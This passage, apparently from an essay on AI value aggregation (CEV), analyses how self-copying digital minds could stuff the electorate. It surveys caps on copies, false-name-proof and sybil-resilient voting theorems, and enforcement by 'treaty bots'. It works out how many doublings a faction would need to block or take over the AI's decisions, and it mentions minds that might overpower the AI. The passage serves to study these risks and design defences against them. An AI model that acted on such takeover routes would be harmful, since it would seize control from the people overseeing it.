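
Suppose someone proposes halving the power supply to digital minds. Eighty of the copies oppose the proposal, while Ann, her other ten copies and the nine people who never copied themselves support it. In a headcount, the proposal fails by 80 votes to 20. If Ann's lineage shares one vote, the opponents have less than 9% of the weight, and with the cap on newcomers they have 18%. Under either rule the proposal passes, although four-fifths of the people oppose it and it affects them most.

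The shared vote, the discount for each further copy, the permanent cap and the cut-off date all seem unjust by this stage. They were reasonable when the 90 copies were a device for multiplying one person's opinion, which they no longer are. The waiting period gives each copy a full vote, and so does the similarity discount if the copies have become different enough. Counting hours still gives each copy less than half the weight of the uncopied people, although it would give the same weight to any other thirty-year-old.

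If the copies had not diverged, the waiting period and the count of hours would still give the lineage an overwhelming majority. The similarity discount would prevent this, as long as Ann had not disguised the copies.

Combining these rules might work better than using any one of them. New copies could share their creator's vote at first and gain weight gradually as they lived apart, with a yearly limit on the total weight all new minds could gain. Ann could still win eventually if her copies stayed loyal, but she would have to support 90 people for decades, and some might change their minds.

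### A share of the vote and a share of the wealth

Limiting a group's weight is different from guaranteeing it a share of resources, though the two are easy to confuse. If the AI does whatever has the most support, a group with 10% of the weight may get nothing it wants, while a group guaranteed 10% of the resources keeps them however the others vote.

Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would benefit far more than humans from the same resources. Humans could get everything, the digital minds could get everything, or the digital minds could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third division is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as giving everything to humans,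 because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. Both sides therefore have reason to accept this division before they know who will be stronger.

The two authors also suggest minimum claims for humans, starting with the most secure. They propose that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe, and that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, spread widely. If 8.3 billion people divided 0.01% of all resources equally, each would have about 12 quadrillionths, well above the suggested minimum. With 10%, each would have about a thousand times as much.

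Such guarantees reduce the need for a cap on votes. If the nine uncopied people in Ann's group can never lose their homes or income, being outvoted is less dangerous for them. But the guarantee covers only what they want for themselves. Someone who cannot bear the thought of the majority running simulations full of suffering minds needs some influence over the other 99.99%.

Ann's copies could also have separate incomes while they share a vote. That would solve half of Schwitzgebel's dilemma, since a copy who wanted an independent life would not be poor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to let digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property could also make a takeover easier if a large lineage worked and saved until it owned most of the economy.

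A guaranteed income for every mind also has to be funded. *Ideas wanted* points out that someone content to live on the minimum could make as many copies as possible and leave the government to pay or collapse. Creators might therefore have to give each new mind enough money to live on as well as part of their own vote.

### Who sets the numbers

Somebody has to choose the 20%, the 18 years or the tenth. In a comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, JGWeissman suggests first extrapolating a small group of moral philosophers and asking them only how to weight everyone else fairly. In reply, kodos96 asks who would choose the philosophers, and jokes that we could extrapolate an even smaller group to choose them. JGWeissman answers that a small group will design the AI anyway, and that choosing people who care about fairness is far easier than writing down everything humanity values.

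torekp would rather ask everyone what is fair. Dr. Evil's copies would honestly answer that they do not care, so they would have no effect on the rules. But Vladimir_Nesov points out that an evil person might honestly believe it fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe, and there would be a trillion of him to say so. The question of fairness therefore has to go to a group that nobody has yet packed with copies. That is a reason to settle the first version of the rule before launch, even though the people who settle it will have an interest in keeping their own weight high.

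### Enforcing a cap over many rounds

The AI could enforce a limit on weight by itself, since it does the counting, though it would need to recognise copies. Licensing, by contrast, requires somebody to find unlicensed minds and stop them from running. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors, which could help, but they also say that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

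They also describe "treaty bots", AIs that two parties build to enforce an agreement between them. Because digital minds can be copied exactly, a society could employ any number of enforcers with the same commitment to, say, minority rights. The same method could equally protect a tyranny. Enforcing a cap this way would also require another large population of identical minds, and the designers would have to keep the enforcers from counting as voters.

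Both sides have to trust the enforcer. If humans and digital minds build it together, the side with less technical skill may miss a vulnerability that the other has hidden. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can design a good enough one. Humans might manage this in the first few years but find it much harder later, when digital minds are far ahead of them.

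It may also be hard to get the capped minds to accept the arrangement. *Artificial Persons* refers to philosopher John Rawls's view that people have reason to cooperate on fair terms when they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to each other, and dependent on the same limited resources. Artificial persons could copy themselves easily and live indefinitely, so they might not need human cooperation. If they outnumber everyone else and can overpower the AI, they will keep to a cap only as long as they think it is fair or useful.

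### Letting a later base repeal the cap

Suppose the AI enforces the cap, and Ann's copies ask the base to repeal it. Whether they succeed depends on which weights apply to that vote. If everyone counts equally, Ann's lineage has 91 votes out of 100 and can repeal the cap on its own. If the capped weights apply, it has 28% of the vote and needs the support of three of the other nine people, who have 8% each. If the lineage shares a single vote, it needs five of them.

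The cap is useless if votes on repealing it are counted equally, so a lasting cap has to apply to those votes too. But the original members then decide whether to give up their own advantage, and may never do so. The 1719 Peerage Bill would have left the existing lords in a similar position. By Jefferson's standard, a permanent cap would also be a law that the living had no chance to make for themselves.

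Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. Abolishing the cap too soon would be one such choice, since Ann's copies could outvote any later attempt to restore it. Keeping the cap is easier to reverse, because the members can still admit the copies fully in a later round. The members could also compensate the copies for the years when they had less say, much as Bostrom and Shulman suggest compensating early AIs for restrictions imposed for public safety. But compensation would not undo a decision that had used up the resources or closed off the way of life the copies wanted, so the AI would have to postpone some of those decisions until the copies could take part.

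The designers could also have the cap expire separately for each copy instead of for all of them at once. A copy might begin with a share of its creator's vote and get a full vote after 18 years, whether or not the original members still approved. The cap would still apply to newer copies, so making many at once would not let them take over. The original members would know from the start that they could not limit everyone else's votes permanently, and each copy would know when it would get a full vote.

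## Voting rules that extra identities cannot manipulate

Most ways of limiting the weight of copies work only if the AI can tell who is a copy. The AI would not need to know this if it combined people's values using a rule under which nobody could gain by adding members. Online polls have a similar problem, because one person can vote from several email accounts. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which voting rules would give people nothing to gain by doing this.

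### What a second ballot can gain

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by casting extra ballots under other identities. Majority rule fails this test. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of one voter who prefers A and two who prefer B. If the first voter opens two more accounts and votes with them, A wins three to two.

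A rule satisfies participation if no voter does better by not voting. It is anonymous if it doesn't matter which voter cast which ballot, and neutral if it treats all the options alike. Ignoring the ballots and drawing a winner at random meets all three conditions, but it gives people no reason to vote.

With two options, the unanimity rule does slightly better. It picks an option if every ballot is for it, and otherwise tosses a coin. Consider a voter who prefers A. If nobody else votes for B, one ballot is enough for A to win. If the others are divided, a coin toss decides the result no matter what this voter does. If all the others vote for B, one ballot for A forces a coin toss, and a second ballot for A adds nothing.

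The drawback is that A and B are equally likely to win even if 999 people want A and only one wants B. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that no anonymous and neutral rule can be more responsive than this and still satisfy participation and false-name-proofness. With more than two options, every rule that meets these conditions picks an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. If a thousand people all rank the same option first out of ten, even the most responsive of these rules chooses it only when it is in the pair, which happens one time in five.

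### Why the number of supporters stops mattering

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) starts from a weaker requirement than Conitzer's. A voter must not gain by repeating the same ballot, whereas Conitzer's requirement also covers extra ballots that differ from the first. The paper's rules always determine the result without randomness.

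Suppose Ben has voted, and someone adds a second ballot identical to his. False-name-proofness implies that Ben likes the result without the second ballot at least as much as the result with it. Participation implies that whoever cast the second ballot likes the result with it at least as much as the result without it. They rank all the options in the same order, with no ties, so the second ballot cannot change the result.

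We can then add a twin for Ben and remove Ben without changing the result. Doing this for every voter replaces all the names but keeps all the ballots. The rule must therefore be anonymous, even though we didn't require it to be.

The same reasoning explains the coin toss at 999 to one. Of the 999 ballots for A, 998 are repeats, so the rule must treat the case like one vote against one. If Ann votes for A and Ben votes for B, and we swap the names of the two options, a neutral rule must pick the other option. But the swap only exchanges Ann's ballot with Ben's, and an anonymous rule must ignore that. A rule that never tosses a coin cannot do both, so it must favour one of the options whenever people disagree. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no such rule can be neutral if voters may rank the options in any order.

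### Deciding several measures at once

More rules resist manipulation by extra identities when people vote on a list of measures and judge each one separately. Economists call such preferences separable, meaning that adding a measure someone likes always improves the package for them, whatever else is in it. Two simple rules then qualify. One adopts every measure that at least one voter wants, and the other adopts only those that all voters want. Under either rule, a voter gains nothing by casting more than one ballot.

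The first of these would be a disaster for CEV, because if a single person wanted the world turned into paperclips, it would be. The second gives everyone a veto.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe a less extreme rule, which ignores repeated ballots and adopts a measure if it appears on more than half of the different ones. It meets their version of false-name-proofness but not Conitzer's. Suppose Ann wants only measure X, Ben only Y and Carol only Z. Each measure appears on one ballot out of three, so none passes. Ann then makes two copies, one voting for X and Y and the other for X and Z. X is now on three of five different ballots, while Y and Z are on two each, so only X passes. She could also defeat a similarity discount by varying her copies.

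Even these rules fail when one measure affects the value of another. Someone might want digital minds to have either full votes or the freedom to copy themselves, but think that having both would be worse than having neither. Suppose this person's first choice is free copying, and another voter wants only full votes. If one supporter is enough to adopt a measure, both measures pass, and the first person would have done better not to vote.

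Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when voters may have any preferences over packages of measures, no rule can be false-name-proof and satisfy participation if it also uses only each voter's favourite package, treats the measures alike and allows any package to win. An AI that reads minds could use more than people's favourites. But most wishes about the distant future would probably still be of the kind that causes this difficulty, because what people want from one decision depends on how the others turn out.

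### Making extra votes expensive

These results assume that extra votes are free, whereas copies need hardware. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that getting your way is worth 1 and that every vote after your first costs c. If A has a votes and B has b, with a at least as large as b and both above zero, the most responsive false-name-proof rule chooses A with probability

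min{1, 1/2 + c(a − b)}.

An extra vote raises your preferred option's chance of winning by at most c, the cost of casting that vote. If c is 0.15, a lead of five votes to two gives A a 95% chance. Close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice when the electorate is very large.

That is encouraging for online polls, but much less so for a vote that decides who controls the future. If running a mind for the day of the count costs a dollar and winning is worth $10 billion to someone, c is one ten-billionth. A plan with 60% support among 8.3 billion people leads by 1.66 billion votes, which gives it only a 67% chance of winning. It would need about 80% support to be certain of winning.

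The rule also fails if people share the cost of extra votes. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters each add one vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. A rule that also prevents this has to respond much less to votes. Wagman and Conitzer calculate that when c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of preferring A is between one third and two thirds, such a rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Copies who all support the same cause are the kind of group that would share costs.

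### Sybil attacks

Computer networks face the same problem. A network may store a file on several machines so that one faulty machine cannot lose it, but this fails if they are all the same machine under different names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this kind of deception, and researchers now call a fake or duplicate identity a sybil.

Without a trusted authority to check identities, a computer can only set tasks that one machine could not do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. Douceur shows that an attacker with ten times the minimum resources can still present ten identities. The computer must also test all the identities at the same time, or one machine can pass the tests one after another under different names. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a large enough group of attackers can vouch for as many false ones as they like.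 Douceur concludes that large networks cannot realistically meet the conditions for preventing such attacks without a central authority.

An AI that reads everyone's mind could be that authority. But Douceur's tests would not detect running copies, because each copy has its own computing power and could solve its own puzzle. Under these tests, whoever owned the most hardware would get the most identities.

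### Tolerating a limited share of fakes

Another approach is to accept that some voters are fake (sybils) and make change harder. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, openly give up neutrality and favour the status quo. They build on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), which treats the present state of affairs as an option in every vote. They want a rule to be safe, meaning sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and live, meaning the genuine voters can still change the status quo even if the sybils object.

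Let σ be the share of voters who are sybils. In the worst case for safety, all of them vote for a change. Together with half of the genuine voters, they make up

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

of the total. If a change needs more votes than that, it can pass only if most genuine voters support it. The table shows what this means for the genuine voters when every sybil opposes the change instead.

| Share of sybils | Votes needed for a change | Support needed among genuine voters if all sybils oppose it |
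|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| one third | more than two thirds | impossible |

Once a third of the voters are sybils, they can block every change, even one that all the genuine voters want.

Abstention lowers that limit. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, add imaginary votes for the status quo and let μ be the share of all voters who are genuine but do not vote. Safety and liveness are possible together only if

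3σ + 2μ < 1,

and they prove that no rule can do better. With 20% sybils, abstention must stay below 20%. If those who abstain have the same views on average as those who vote, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, and up to 40% can abstain. Nobody stays at home when an AI extrapolates everyone, but people whose wishes it cannot predict would be in much the same position as abstainers. If they made up 40% of the base and might lean either way, the rule could tolerate fewer than 7% sybils.

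If we treat copies as sybils, a faction that starts with one member in a hundred and doubles every round exceeds one third of the population at the sixth doubling. It would take control at the seventh under majority rule, but never under the rule of Shahaf and colleagues, as long as the threshold keeps rising with the number of copies. Even under their rule, though, the faction can block anything from the sixth doubling on, including a ban on further copying.

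The status quo for a powerful AI is also unclear. In the first round, it might be a world in which the AI does nothing and people keep dying of diseases it could cure. In later rounds, it would presumably be the previous result, so a faction that got its way once could defend its gains with a third of the base. Similarly, the House of Lords could hold up reform in 1832 but couldn't pass anything alone.

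### Coherence as a defence

CEV has a milder bias against action than a unanimity rule, under which a single objector could stop everything. Yudkowsky writes that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", but one objector could not stop everything under CEV.

Yudkowsky did not say how much agreement the AI would need. Suppose it needs 80% support to carry out a plan, and the base has 100 members. To force through a plan that all of them oppose, someone would have to create 400 supporters, whereas 101 would be enough under majority rule. But blocking a plan that all 100 members want would take only 26 new opponents, compared with 100 under majority rule.

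The higher threshold therefore makes it harder to take over and easier to obstruct, and it only briefly delays a takeover. A faction that starts with one member and doubles each round has 32 members after five rounds, enough to block a plan, and 512 after nine, enough to force its own through.

CEV's other safeguards may favour manufactured minds. CEV gives a wish less weight if it is hard to predict or if the person would reach it only after changing a great deal, and this reduction is larger for wishes that something be done than for wishes that something not be done. These safeguards would greatly reduce the weight of ordinary people's wishes about the far future, but would barely affect the wishes of a mind built around one fixed goal.

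Preventing something also needs less agreement when it rules out only a narrow part of the possible future. A faction too small to get the AI to promote its religion might be large enough to get it to prevent one of another religion's ceremonies. Factions could break many positive plans into small prohibitions like this, so the AI would need some way to recognise when a series of vetoes added up to such a plan.

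### Bargaining as if a lottery would decide

The AI could also let people's extrapolated representatives negotiate, but then the outcome depends on what they expect to happen if the talks fail. Arbital mentions a parliament of this kind, which Nick Bostrom first suggested for people unsure which moral theory is right. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each side's chance equal to its share of the votes, but no lottery takes place. The post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a description of this as a "fake randomization step".

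The pretence protects minorities, because delegates who thought the majority would simply win would have no reason to offer anyone else anything. But it also gives enormous power to a small faction who sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else. Thomas Cederborg raises this objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, where the faction are fanatics who want to punish heretics. The heretics' delegates accept a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the maximum one, and even the lesser punishment can be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

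Copies make this easier. As Conitzer and Yokoo point out, choosing a random dictator is not false-name-proof, because someone with more identities is more likely to be drawn. Suppose N ordinary people value a good future at 1 each, and k fanatics would create one worth −H to each of them. The lottery is worse than nothing for the ordinary people when

k × H > N.

With 8.3 billion people and an H of 100, it would take more than 83 million fanatics, a number a single fanatic could reach by doubling 27 times. If H is a million, 8,300 are enough, which takes 14 doublings. Winning a majority by headcount would take 33 doublings.

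The post about the parliament says that its delegates should not use blackmail, though nobody has fully specified what that means. Such a rule would not stop Cederborg's fanatics, because they are not bluffing. Nor would it stop a more calculating attacker, who could build minds that sincerely want to torture everyone else and would be almost as happy for their maker to rule the world. Every delegate would be honest, but the others would still have good reason to hand over power to the maker.

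Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule works however many fanatics there are, because it depends on what they want rather than how many of them want it, so the AI would never need to determine which of them are copies.

The rule would not stop every possible use of copies. Dr. Evil may want all the matter in the galaxy for himself without having any preference about other people. The rule might also protect his copies. If everyone else wants a trillion copies to share one vote, that preference is about the copies, does not come from concern for them, and would presumably meet with their objection. Read literally, the rule would require the AI to ignore that preference.

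### A false name and a second person

The theorems about false names assume that an extra identity has no interests of its own. If someone votes from three email accounts, we wrong nobody by ignoring two of them. But if Ann makes two copies of herself and they go on to lead their own lives, ignoring them may deprive two people of a say.

Rules that are immune to false names have to treat 999 people in exact agreement like one person with 999 accounts, because the ballots look the same. That would be unfair even in a world without copies, since ordinary people would also lose the weight of their numbers. For those numbers to count, an AI has to find out who is behind each ballot.

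The approach that tolerates a limited share of fakes lets the number of supporters affect the result, but somebody has to decide who is fake. Suppose the base is again Ann's group of ten and her 90 copies, and the AI counts the copies as sybils. Any change then needs more than 95% of the vote. Thirty years later, all 90 copies and five of the original ten vote for a larger power supply for digital minds. The proposal fails because the 95 people who support it, out of 100, make up exactly 95% of the vote.

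Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of sybils by checking whether a random sample of voters are genuine, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. If the AI checked Ann's copies thirty years after she made them, it might reasonably conclude that none were fake, and the threshold would fall back to a simple majority. On the day she made them, it would find 90 minds with exactly her memories and opinions, and it would still have to decide whether each was a person with a claim to be counted.
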